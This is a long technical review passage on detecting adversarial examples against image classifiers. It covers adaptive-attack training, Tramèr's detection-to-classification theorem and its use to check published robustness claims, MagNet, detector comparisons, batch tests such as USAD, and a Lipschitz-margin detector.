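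During training, the attack takes seven PGD steps within a cap of 8 grey levels. It pushes the classifier towards a chosen wrong label and the verifier away from the right one. It also pushes the classifier's inner activations towards those produced by genuine images of the wrong class. To give the attack a target for these activations, Vashagh and Razavi-Far first select up to 256 late-layer activations per class that best separate genuine images of the class from adversarial images aimed at it. The typical values of these activations on genuine images form the class's signature, which the system needs only for training.

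The verifier's loss also includes terms to preserve its performance on clean images. Even so, it labelled 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the classifier. This doesn't lower the classifier's accuracy, but the verifier may cause a false alarm when it has low confidence on a clean image.

The table shows the share of successful attacks that the verifier detected at a false positive rate of 5%. Every attack took the verifier into account. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the AutoAttack images went through a further round of PGD against the verifier.

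| Dataset | PGD | APGD | AutoAttack, refined | C&W type, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 38.6% | 39.0% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | 41.7% | 42.1% | 43.0% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 46.9% | 47.0% | 46.9% | 62.0% |

The verifier missed more than half of the L∞ attacks, but the four other detectors each caught at most 2.4% at the same false positive rate when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked them through their own scores. The researchers also checked that every adversarial image fooled the classifier and stayed within the perturbation limit, so failed attacks can't have inflated the verifier's results.

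Detection improved without the signatures. The AUC against PGD rose from 79.1% to 83.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.5% to 85.5% on SVHN, and fewer attacks escaped. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images. One plausible reason they weakened detection is that the training attack must also match a signature, so it challenges the verifier less. Detection depended on training against adaptive attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed this training in a CIFAR-10 test, the AUC fell from 81.7% to 1.0%, and 99.8% of attacks escaped.

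### Unseen attacks, other norms and larger caps

The min-max objective covers every perturbation within the cap, whichever attack produces it. In principle, it therefore protects against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which training on a mixture of fixed attacks can't do. The verifier's results partly support this. It was trained only on PGD images, but its detection rates on APGD and refined AutoAttack images were within about a percentage point of its rates on PGD images. All three attacks follow gradients, though, so this is a fairly easy test of the principle.

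The objective gives no guarantee against perturbations that exceed the cap or are measured in another norm. The verifier caught hardly any of the L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but on STL-10 it did better against the L2 attack than against the others. Image size may explain this difference. An L∞ cap of ε also limits a perturbation's L2 size to ε times the square root of the number of values in the image. For detectors trained with an L∞ cap, the table compares that limit with the L2 limit in each test. All perturbation sizes are for pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale, and the STL-10 row assumes that the network received the images at their original 96 by 96 pixels.

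| Detector | Largest L2 size allowed in training | L2 limit in the test | AUC on the L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, MNIST zeros | 8.4 | 5.0 | 96.4% |
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 airplanes | 1.7 | 0.3 | 98.1% |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far, STL-10 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 87.9% |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far, SVHN | 1.7 | 3.0 | 71.5% |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 64.5% |

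Detection remained effective when the L2 attack was smaller overall than the perturbations allowed in training, and got much worse when it was larger. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only five results, with different detectors and attacks, but it suggests that the failures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN come at least partly from the size of the perturbations and not only from the change of norm.

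Training a detector gets harder as the cap grows. Yin and colleagues started each CIFAR-10 detector from an ordinary trained classifier. At a cap of 2 grey levels, a detector became robust within a few thousand updates. At a cap of 8, training had not converged after 20,000 updates, and the detector had become slightly worse at separating clean images of its class from clean images of other classes. On ImageNet, they confirmed robustness only for a dog detector trained at a cap of about 5 grey levels, with an AUC of about 97%. They report that detectors trained at much larger caps didn't become robust.

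Computing time also limits what builders can try. Every attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the networks under attack, so with 100 steps, most of the computing goes into making the training images. Lapid and colleagues used only 50 ImageNet classes for this reason. Yin and colleagues' design also needs a separate network for each class. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using the detectors alone as a classifier took about ten times as long per image as an ordinary classifier, and a problem with 1,000 classes would need 1,000 detectors. The verifier takes much less computing to run because it adds only one forward pass per image, regardless of the number of classes.

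## Checking a robustness claim by converting it to a classifier

Re-testing a published detector takes its code, an attack designed to evade it and a lot of computing. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) offers a check that takes only arithmetic. Its main theorem is that anyone with a detector robust to every attack within a distance ε can turn it into a classifier robust to every attack within ε/2. This classifier is far too slow to use, but building it needs no further training. A reader can compare its implied robustness with that of the best real classifiers, which researchers have measured for years. If the implied classifier is much more robust, either the detector represents an unreported breakthrough in classification or it is less robust than claimed.

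### Robustness with and without rejection

The theorem treats the protected classifier and its detector as a single system, g, which either labels an image or rejects it. An ordinary classifier, f, always gives a label. For a random clean image x with correct label y, the robust risks of the two are

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f)=\Pr\big[f(z)\ne y \text{ for some } z \text{ with } d(x,z)\le\varepsilon\big]$$

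$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(g)=\Pr\big[g(x)\ne y,\ \text{or } g(z)\notin\{y,\text{reject}\} \text{ for some } z \text{ with } d(x,z)\le\varepsilon\big]$$

Here d is the distance between two images in the chosen norm. Robust accuracy is one minus the risk. Both definitions concern the worst case, so x counts as a failure if any image z within ε of it gets a wrong label, even if no known attack would find z. The system g may reject perturbed images, but it must label the clean one correctly.

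### The construction and its proof

Suppose g is robust at a cap of 8 grey levels. The new classifier f receives an image z, which an attacker may have changed by up to 4 levels, and labels it in two steps:

1. Run g on z. If g gives a label, output that label.
2. If g rejects z, search all the images within 4 levels of z for one that g accepts, and output g's label for that image. If there is none, guess.

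To see why this works for any ε, take a clean image x on which g is robust at ε, and let z be any image within ε/2 of x. If g accepts z, its label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If g rejects z, the search is bound to find something, since x itself is within ε/2 of z and g accepts x. The search may find a different image x′ first, but the triangle inequality guarantees that x′ is also close to x:

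$$d(x,x')\le d(x,z)+d(z,x')\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

Since g accepts x′ and is robust on x up to ε, its label for x′ must be y. So f labels every image within ε/2 of x correctly. This holds for every clean image on which g is robust, so f's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as g's robust accuracy with rejection at ε. f is also at least as accurate as g on clean images, because it repeats every label g outputs.

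The proof requires only that the distance measure satisfy the triangle inequality, so it covers L0, L2 and L∞. It doesn't cover adversarial patches, where the attacker replaces one region of the picture, because the usual measure of a patch's size (the number of adjoining pixels it changes) doesn't satisfy that inequality.

Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If one or two bits flip, the result is not a valid message, and the receiver can detect the error. But the receiver can correct the error only if one bit flipped, by choosing the nearer valid message, so 010 becomes 000. In the theorem, clean images correspond to valid messages and perturbations correspond to flipped bits.

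Limits that researchers have proved for all classifiers, however slow, therefore apply to detectors too. Tsipras and colleagues showed in 2019 that for some artificial tasks, any classifier that is accurate on clean data must have a high robust risk at some distance ε. By the theorem, a detector for such a task must have the same problem at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 at this point, which looks like a slip, since the theorem gives twice the distance.)

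#### The converse

A classifier f that is robust at ε/2 also gives a system g that is robust at ε. Given an image z, g searches within ε/2 of z for an image that f labels differently from z. If it finds one, it rejects z. Otherwise, it returns f's label for z.

Suppose f is robust on x at ε/2. Then g accepts x with the correct label y, because f gives that label to everything within ε/2 of x. Let z be any image within ε of x that g accepts. The image halfway between x and z is within ε/2 of both. f labels this image y because it is close to x. f must also give it the same label as z, or g would have rejected z. So z's label is y. The argument requires a halfway image, which always exists for L2 and L∞ but not for L0 when the number of changed pixels is odd.

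Detection and classification are thus equally hard, apart from speed and the factor of two in distance. Certified defences, whose robustness is proven instead of tested, fit that factor to within about two points. In the converse construction, however, the system g rejects every clean image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2, so its accuracy on clean images drops to f's robust accuracy.

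### Converting published error rates

Few detector papers report the robust risk with rejection, but many give enough to estimate it. At a fixed threshold,

$$1-R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}\ \ge\ 1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}-R$$

where FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the share of adversarial images the detector misses, and R is the protected classifier's own error rate on clean images. The system can fail on an image only if the classifier mislabels the clean version, the detector flags the clean version, or the detector misses an adversarial version. Adding the three rates counts some images twice, so the true robust accuracy may be higher than the formula gives.

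The bound holds only if FNR is the share of images for which some perturbation within the cap evades the detector. Published rates usually come from a few fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats them as approximations of the worst case. Every conversion below therefore assumes that the reported rates would hold for all attacks.

Raghuram and colleagues, for example, reported a CIFAR-10 detector in 2021 that missed at most 19% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of at most 20%. The attacks took the detector into account and could change each image by an L2 distance of at most 4. The classifier's error was 5%, so the robust accuracy with rejection is at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56%. That implies that a classifier exists with 56% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of at that distance had 10%.

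The results for Miller and colleagues' detector, which looks for inner-layer activity unusual for every class, convert to a robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9, or about 13 grey levels per value. The implied classifier would have a robust accuracy of 75% at half that distance, 1.45, compared with 30% for the best real classifier.

#### Gong and colleagues' 99%

Gong and colleagues' detector isn't in Tramèr's survey, but they published the numbers needed to convert it. Their CIFAR-10 classifier got 17.21% of clean images wrong. The detector trained at an ε of 0.03 wrongly flagged 0.04% of clean images and missed 0.03% of FGSM images at the same ε. If those rates held for every attack within the cap, the robust accuracy with rejection would be at least

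$$1-0.0004-0.0003-0.1721=0.8272$$

The implied classifier would have a robust accuracy of about 83% at a perturbation cap of 0.015, or 3.8 grey levels. The best classifier of 2021 trained without outside data had about 79% at 4 levels. Its accuracy fell six points between 2 and 4 levels, so the difference in cap accounts for only about half a point of the gap.

The implied classifier would lose less than a tenth of a point of accuracy between clean images and the worst possible perturbation, which seems harder to believe than its three-point lead over the record because real classifiers lose far more. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of a small ResNet-18 at every cap from 1 to 16 grey levels. After adversarial training, it labelled 84.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, much like Gong and colleagues' classifier, but only 68.9% at a cap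 of 4. With ordinary training, its accuracy fell from 94.4% on clean images to 49.1% at a cap of 1 and zero at a cap of 4.

Gong and colleagues' test at 0.01 is direct evidence that the rates don't hold for every attack. The detector caught only 0.3% of the images made at 0.01, all of which are also within a cap of 0.03. If most of those images fooled the classifier, the worst-case FNR is close to 100% and the formula provides no guarantee.

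### The survey of 14 detectors

Tramèr converted the claims of 14 published detectors, two of which had claims on two datasets each. Five of the detectors, by Lee, Li, Roth, Jha, Yu and their respective colleagues, were not discussed earlier. The table gives the robust accuracy each claim implies for a classifier at half the distance, and the accuracy of the strong classifier Tramèr used for comparison.

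| Detector | Dataset | Claimed distance | Implied accuracy at half the distance | Real classifier there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| LID | MNIST | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | L2 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| KD-BU | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
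| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| *Feature Squeezing* | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| NIC | ImageNet | L∞ 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
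| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors, if as robust as reported, would imply a classifier better than the state of the art. The exceptions are those of Roth and colleagues and Jha and colleagues. Their claims could still be overstated, since a detector can be much weaker than reported even when the reported result implies a classifier no better than the state of the art.

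The MNIST claim at a distance of 8.9 fails an even simpler check. The average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class is much smaller than 8.9, so an attacker allowed to change an image by that much could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8. No detector can be robust to such a replacement, and the attack used in the test must have missed it.

Most of the 12 papers tested only fixed attacks and concluded that the detector was robust in general. Others designed attacks against their own detector, but those attacks were probably too weak. Tramèr compares this to a warning sign that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives for mistaken mathematical proofs: the method would also yield a much stronger result that the authors never discuss.

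### Whether newer classifiers change the verdicts

RobustBench, the usual ranking of robust classifiers, tests each one with AutoAttack at a fixed cap. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled its 186 robust models in July 2026, the newest of them from 2024. These are the best in each category:

| Category | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
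| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% |

Amini and colleagues set all four records by modifying networks that others had already made robust. Their method replaces inner activations close to their usual average with the average itself, so small variations there no longer affect the output. This also hides part of the gradient from an attacker, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. They designed an attack to get around this, and it lowered a small network's accuracy only from 53.9% to 53.6%, compared with 51.6% without the method. Even if the method added nothing, the CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 would still be 73.71%, and none of the verdicts below would change.

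The records cover only four caps, but the claims in the survey convert to many others. The best classifier at one cap may not be the best at another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that changing the L2 cap moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking. But a classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the cap grows, so the record at one cap is a ceiling for every ranked classifier at larger caps. Measured accuracies tend to be too high, because attacks miss some perturbations that would work, so the true ceiling may be lower.

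Five of the 12 detectors are still clearly above it:

- Lee and colleagues' claim implies 81% at 10/255 on CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues' implies 80% at 13/255. No ranked classifier exceeds 75.28% even at 8/255.
- Yin and colleagues' claim implies 90% at an L2 distance of 0.85, and the record at 0.5 is 87.28%.
- Hendrycks and Gimpel's claim implies 76% at 5/255 on ImageNet, and the record at 4/255 is 62.12%.
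- NIC's CIFAR-10 claim implies 96% at 2/255. The highest accuracy on clean images among the 98 classifiers in the L∞ category is 95.23%.

The claim by Miller and colleagues implies 75%, which is below the ceiling of 87.28%, so the ceiling alone doesn't rule it out. But a current classifier would reach 75% only if it lost no more than about 12 points between L2 distances of 0.5 and 1.45. That is very unlikely, since the best classifier of 2021 lost 36 points between 0.85 and 1.45. The same reasoning applies to Raghuram and colleagues' CIFAR-10 claim.

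NIC's ImageNet claim implies 68% accuracy at 1/255, but the best current classifier probably reaches about 75% there, if its accuracy changes with the perturbation cap in the same proportions as that of Amini and colleagues' ResNet-18. So the claim no longer implies a record. The verdicts on KD-BU and on Yu and colleagues' detector rested on margins of seven and two points, which newer classifiers may have closed. RobustBench has no category for MNIST or for L2 attacks on ImageNet, so it provides no update for Grosse and colleagues, LID or *Feature Squeezing*. The claims of Roth and colleagues and of Jha and colleagues still imply accuracy below the state of the art.

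By the same rough estimate, the best classifier now reaches about 85% at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, slightly more than Gong and colleagues' figures imply. As classifiers improve, comparing a claim with the record becomes a weaker test. It also helps to compare the implied classifier with a real one that is equally accurate on clean images. Gong and colleagues' figures still fail that comparison by about 14 points.

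#### Two recent detectors

The formula also applies to detectors trained against adaptive attacks. Lapid and colleagues reported that at a cap of 16 grey levels and a false positive rate of 5%, no more than 6% of attacks on both networks succeeded. Subtracting both rates from 100% leaves 89%, minus the classifier's own error. If that error is about 6%, as for the ordinary ResNet-18 above, their CIFAR-10 detectors imply a classifier with 83% robust accuracy at 8/255, almost eight points above the record. This adds to the suspicion that their attack at 16 grey levels was getting stuck.

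Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier caught about 39% of L∞ attacks at a perturbation cap of 8/255, with a false positive rate of 5% and a classifier error of 6.6%. These figures convert to a classifier with only about 27% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is entirely believable.

The converse shows how far such a detector is from what is possible in principle. A small adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 68.9% robust accuracy at 4/255 could be converted into a slow system whose robust accuracy with rejection is at least 68.9% at 8/255. But it would reject at least 16% of clean images, the ones the network labels correctly but an attacker could make it mislabel, so it would raise far more false alarms than the verifier.

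### Does the slowness matter?

The search in the second step is computationally infeasible. If ε/2 is 4 grey levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, so there are about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. A gradient-based search would be faster but could miss the images the detector accepts, so the proof would no longer apply.

A sceptic can therefore accept the theorem and still deny that a surprising implied classifier counts against a detector. Slow classifiers might be much more robust than fast ones, and nobody has built them because they would be impractical to run. Tramèr concedes that the question is open but argues that more computing probably wouldn't help much. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that for one artificial task, robust classifiers need more data than ordinary ones, however much computing is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training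 can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is achieving this on new images. The implied classifier also has an ordinary amount of training, and uses its unlimited computing only when labelling images.

Later work weakens this argument somewhat by showing that more computing improves robustness a little. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the CIFAR-10 record by about three points with a larger network and 300 million images from generative models. But they estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips, and that robust accuracy at 8/255 would level off near 90% however much computing was used. These estimates support Tramèr's side, though they concern computing used for training,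 not for a search at the time of labelling.

Human accuracy can also serve as a benchmark for CIFAR-10. People scored about 90% in a small study, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. A detector paper that claims well over 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 16/255 therefore implies a classifier that is more accurate than people at 8/255.

### Claims the theorem cannot test

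The theorem gives no reason to doubt a detector meant only for attackers who don't know about it. Such a detector may catch every image that PGD produces when aimed at the classifier alone, and still accept many other misclassified images within the perturbation cap. When the implied classifier searches around a rejected image, it may find one of these and output the wrong label. The proof rules this out only for a system that is robust to every perturbation within the cap, so a 99% detection rate on a fixed attack implies no particular robustness at ε/2.

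Wan and Yang reported detection rates above 99% for VoteAlign. These rates may be accurate for attackers who don't know about the detector, and the way to check them is to repeat the test with other attacks designed without knowledge of it.

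## Detectors that need no adversarial training images

A detector trained only on clean images learns what those images look like, or how the classifier normally responds to them, and flags anything that departs from that. Because its training doesn't depend on a particular attack, it can in principle detect attacks that were unknown when it was built. Small perturbations are harder to detect this way because they leave the image close to a clean one.

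### MagNet: reconstruct, compare, repair

Meng and Chen proposed MagNet in 2017 as an alternative to detectors trained on adversarial images. It uses autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. Meng and Chen trained them on clean images by minimising the mean squared difference between each image and its reproduction. They assumed that clean images fill only a small part of the space of all possible images, and that an autoencoder would reproduce images outside that part less accurately.

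The first check is the reconstruction error, where ae(x) is the autoencoder's output for image x:

$$E(x)=\|x-\text{ae}(x)\|_p$$

MagNet rejects an image if its autoencoder's reconstruction error exceeds a threshold set on clean images. On MNIST it checks this error with both the L2 and L1 norms. L2 is more sensitive to large differences in a few pixels, while L1 (the sum of the absolute differences) is more sensitive to small differences spread over the image.

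Some perturbations are too small to raise the reconstruction error much but still change the classifier's output. The second check therefore runs the classifier on both the image and its reproduction, and compares the two sets of class probabilities, P and Q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. When a classifier is very confident, the probabilities for the image and its reproduction can be almost identical even if the raw scores differ. For example, if the first of two classes leads by 20 points of raw score on the image and by 10 on the reproduction, its probability is above 99.99% in both cases. To make such differences easier to detect, Meng and Chen divide the raw scores by a "temperature"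 before converting them to probabilities. With a temperature of 10, the probabilities in this example become 88% and 73%.

If no check rejects the image, MagNet repairs it by giving the classifier an autoencoder's reproduction instead. The reproduction of a slightly perturbed image should be closer to a clean one, so the classifier may label it correctly even though no detector flagged the image.

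The results were good against attackers who didn't know about the defence. The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10, with ε on a 0-to-1 scale. For MagNet, a rejected image also counts as correct.

| Attack | Correct without MagNet | Correct with MagNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| BIM, L∞ 0.01 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| BIM, L2 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 4.5% | 93.4% |
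| C&W, L2 | 0% | 93.7% |
| C&W, L∞ | 0% | 83.0% |
| C&W, L0 | 0% | 77.5% |

On MNIST, MagNet scored above 99% on nine of ten attacks. Six of the ten were so weak that the classifier alone still got at least 72% of the images right, but MagNet also scored above 99% on DeepFool and two versions of C&W.

The checks and the repair step make up for each other's weaknesses. When Meng and Chen raised the confidence setting of the C&W attack, the perturbations grew, so repair worked less often and detection more often. At intermediate settings, neither worked at its best, but on CIFAR-10 the combined score stayed above 80% throughout.

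The defense reduces accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 loss, which Meng and Chen call small, means that the system rejects or misclassifies about 40% more clean images.

#### Against attackers who know about it

Meng and Chen themselves found that MagNet's performance "degraded sharply" when the attacker knew its parameters. Because the C&W attack could target only one network at a time, they removed the detectors and aimed the attack at the classifier and repair network combined. Nearly every attack succeeded. They had expected a result like this because a classifier with a defence in front is just another imperfect classifier. Tramèr later made this argument precise.

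As a remedy, Meng and Chen proposed hiding which autoencoder was in use. They trained eight together, with an extra loss term that favored different outputs, and picked one at random for each test. An attacker who knew everything except which one was in use succeeded about 19% of the time. Guessing would give nearly the same rate, since the attacker picks the right autoencoder one time in eight and then always succeeds, and still succeeds about 7% of the time after a wrong guess. Meng and Chen didn't test an attack on all eight at once, which is what a well-informed attacker would try. Aldahdooh and colleagues list MagNet among the detectors that researchers have since circumvented.

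### Eight detectors side by side

In a 2022 paper, Aldahdooh and colleagues compared three detectors trained on adversarial images with five trained only on clean ones. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because none of the attackers knew about the detectors and newer designs have appeared. Two of the five detectors trained on clean images, DNR and SFAD, have not come up before. DNR trains extra classifiers on several inner layers and rejects an image when their combined confidence is low. SFAD, which Aldahdooh and colleagues designed, combines confidence, uncertainty and disagreement with the protected classifier. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10.

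| Detector | Adversarial training images | Clean images flagged | PGD, L∞ cap of 8 grey levels | PGD, L2 cap of 0.25 | DeepFool | Average of 18 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD-BU | The attack in the test | 4% | 92% | 37% | 54% | 46% |
| LID | The attack in the test | 10% | 94% | 31% | 64% | 67% |
| NSS | PGD only | 7% | 57% | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| Feature squeezing | None | 5% | 8% | 74% | 39% | 44% |
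| MagNet, reconstruction error only | None | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 57% | 10% |
| DNR | None | 10% | 11% | 30% | 30% | 27% |
| SFAD | None | 11% | 29% | 35% | 90% | 52% |
| NIC | None | 10% | 100% | 72% | 85% | 79% |

The false positive rates for KD-BU and LID are averages, because Aldahdooh and colleagues retrained both detectors for every attack. This retraining gave them an advantage that no real defender has, yet NIC beat them on average, with about the same false positive rate as LID. NSS is a more realistic case, and its results support both objections raised in 2017. It was trained on PGD images with perturbation caps from 8 to 128 grey levels. It caught 93% of PGD images at a cap of 16, 57% at 8, and 7% of those with an L2 cap of 0.25, which is roughly one grey level per pixel value.

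Unlike a detector trained on strong attacks, feature squeezing works better on weak ones, because simplifying an image can undo a slight perturbation but not a strong one. It caught 74% of the weak L2 attacks and only 8% of the PGD images with perturbations capped at 8. The two detectors would miss different images, although running both would also combine their false positives.

MagNet did poorly partly because of how it was tested. Aldahdooh and colleagues left out its repair step and its comparison of outputs, and used only the reconstruction-error check. The threshold was also stricter than planned, flagging 0.8% of clean images instead of the target 5%. The row still shows that reconstruction error alone rarely detects small perturbations on CIFAR-10.

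On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, NIC detected 100% of the images from every attack, including rotated photographs and images with only a few altered pixels. This result looks too good, so before relying on it, a builder should check that the clean and adversarial images went through the same processing.

A detector trained without adversarial images is still vulnerable to attackers who know about it. In July 2026, researchers reported that the feature-distance detectors they tested did not withstand such attackers.

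### Testing a batch of images

Evidence too weak to identify a single perturbed image can add up over many images. In the toy model used earlier, with a quarter of the values in a 32×32 image moved by one grey level, the sum of squares detects 11% of perturbed images at a false positive rate of 5%. Adding the sums for 50 such images raises the detection rate to about 87%, because the signal grows with the number of images while the noise grows only with the square root of that number.

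The usual statistic for comparing a batch with clean images is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which helps decide whether two sets come from the same distribution. It starts from a kernel k, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. If x and x′ are random clean images and y and y′ random incoming ones, then

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

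If both sets come from one distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the statistic is zero. In practice, chance makes it differ from zero, so the defender uses a permutation test to set a threshold. The defender pools the two sets, shuffles them, splits them at random into sets of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic, perhaps 100 times. The defender flags the batch if the original statistic is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones. For a clean batch, the original split is equivalent to a random one, so the chance of a false alarm is at most about 5%, whatever the images look like.

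Grosse and colleagues used this test successfully on groups of MNIST digits before they turned to a trained detector. When Carlini and Wagner tried it on CIFAR-10 photographs later in 2017, it failed to detect their attack. In 2021 Gao and colleagues improved the test with SAMMD, which applies the same idea to the classifier's inner features instead of the pixels.

#### USAD

*USAD* (June 2026) attributes the remaining weakness to MMD mostly comparing where two sets of features are centred, whereas an attack may change how widely they spread. USAD therefore computes two other statistics from features near the classifier's output. The first compares the spread of the incoming batch with that of the clean set. For the second, USAD adds slight random noise to each image 200 times, records how the features vary, and compares these patterns between the two sets. It then combines the two statistics,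 weighting them by how they vary on clean batches, and applies a permutation test.

USAD detected practically every batch of 50 adversarial images at caps of 4/255 and above, for five attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Smaller batches were often enough. The table shows the share of batches detected on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 4/255. In the last column, the attacker also tried to lower USAD's statistic.

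| Images in the batch | SAMMD | USAD | USAD, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 100% | 82% |
| 20 | 49% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 83% | 100% | 100% |

Small perturbations are still a problem, though at lower caps. Against AutoAttack with batches of 50, USAD detected every batch at 2/255 but only 30% of batches at 1/255. The results for the informed attacker are encouraging, but the iterated attacks in these experiments took only five steps, and attacks with more steps might do better.

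An attacker can also evade the test more easily by sending fewer adversarial images. USAD detected 90% of batches when 20 of the 50 images were adversarial, but 35% when 10 were. The first statistic alone detected 78% of the batches with 10 adversarial images, but an informed attacker could fool it much more easily. If 1 in 1,000 inputs is adversarial, a batch of 50 will rarely contain more than one, and the test will flag a batch with one adversarial image hardly more often than a clean batch.

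A batch test can't classify a single image. USAD's measure of spread averages over pairs of incoming images, so it needs at least two. Even with a large batch, the false-alarm guarantee applies only to the batch as a whole, which may contain any mixture of clean and adversarial images. *USAD* shows how to rank images by their contribution to the statistic, but offers no guarantee for the ranking and recommends using a per-image detector after the batch test raises an alarm.

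The test can also flag harmless changes. It checks whether incoming images differ from the reference set, so it may flag pictures a camera takes after dark if the reference images were taken at noon. The defender needs clean reference images that match current conditions, as well as access to the classifier's internal features.

### The Lipschitz-margin detector

The detectors so far rely on examples of clean images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, from October 2026, relies instead on the fact that a small perturbation can't push an image far past a decision boundary. It calculates how far using a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a network's outputs can change. Moving the input by a distance d moves the outputs by at most L × d.

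Let the margin q be the lead of the winning class over the runner-up. Suppose the classifier labels a clean image x "cat", and an attacker changes it by δ into an image x̂ that gets the label "dog". On x, cat leads dog by at least q(x). On x̂, dog leads cat by at least q(x̂). The difference between the two scores has therefore moved by at least q(x) + q(x̂), and for the L2 norm it can move by at most √2 × L times the size of δ. So

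$$q(x)+q(\hat{x})\le\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The defender doesn't know x, but q(x) can't be negative, so the detector flags every image whose margin is at most √2 × L × ε. This rule catches every successful attack within the cap ε, regardless of the algorithm that produced it or how much the attacker knows.

The same formula raises the threshold in proportion to the cap on perturbation size. Any clean image with a margin below the threshold becomes a false positive, so large caps are impractical. Neither objection from 2017 applies here, because the method covers unseen attacks and small perturbations are its easiest case.

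#### Ordinary classifiers

The full guarantee needs a valid value of L for the whole network. Some networks, such as SortNet, have L = 1 by design, but this lowers their accuracy on clean images. For ordinary networks, the computable bounds are too loose to be useful, so the paper estimates a local value of L for each image.

The simpler of its two detectors attacks the incoming image, taking up to ten steps within the cap, and estimates L from how far the margin falls. This estimate cancels out of the detector's formula, so the detector simply flags the image if the defender's attack changes its label. If an incoming image is adversarial, its clean original lies within ε of it and has a different label, so the detector misses an attack only when the search fails to find an image with a different label.

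The other detector also moves from the image to a nearby point where the margin is larger, and has similar false positive rates. The table compares the simpler detector's false positive rates on three ordinary networks with those of the fully guaranteed rule on SortNet. The ViT is a transformer, a newer type of network. Caps are L2 distances, with pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Cap | SortNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet |
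|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 29.5% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 74.8% | 24.6% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 14.0% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | not given | 54.8% | 25.0% |

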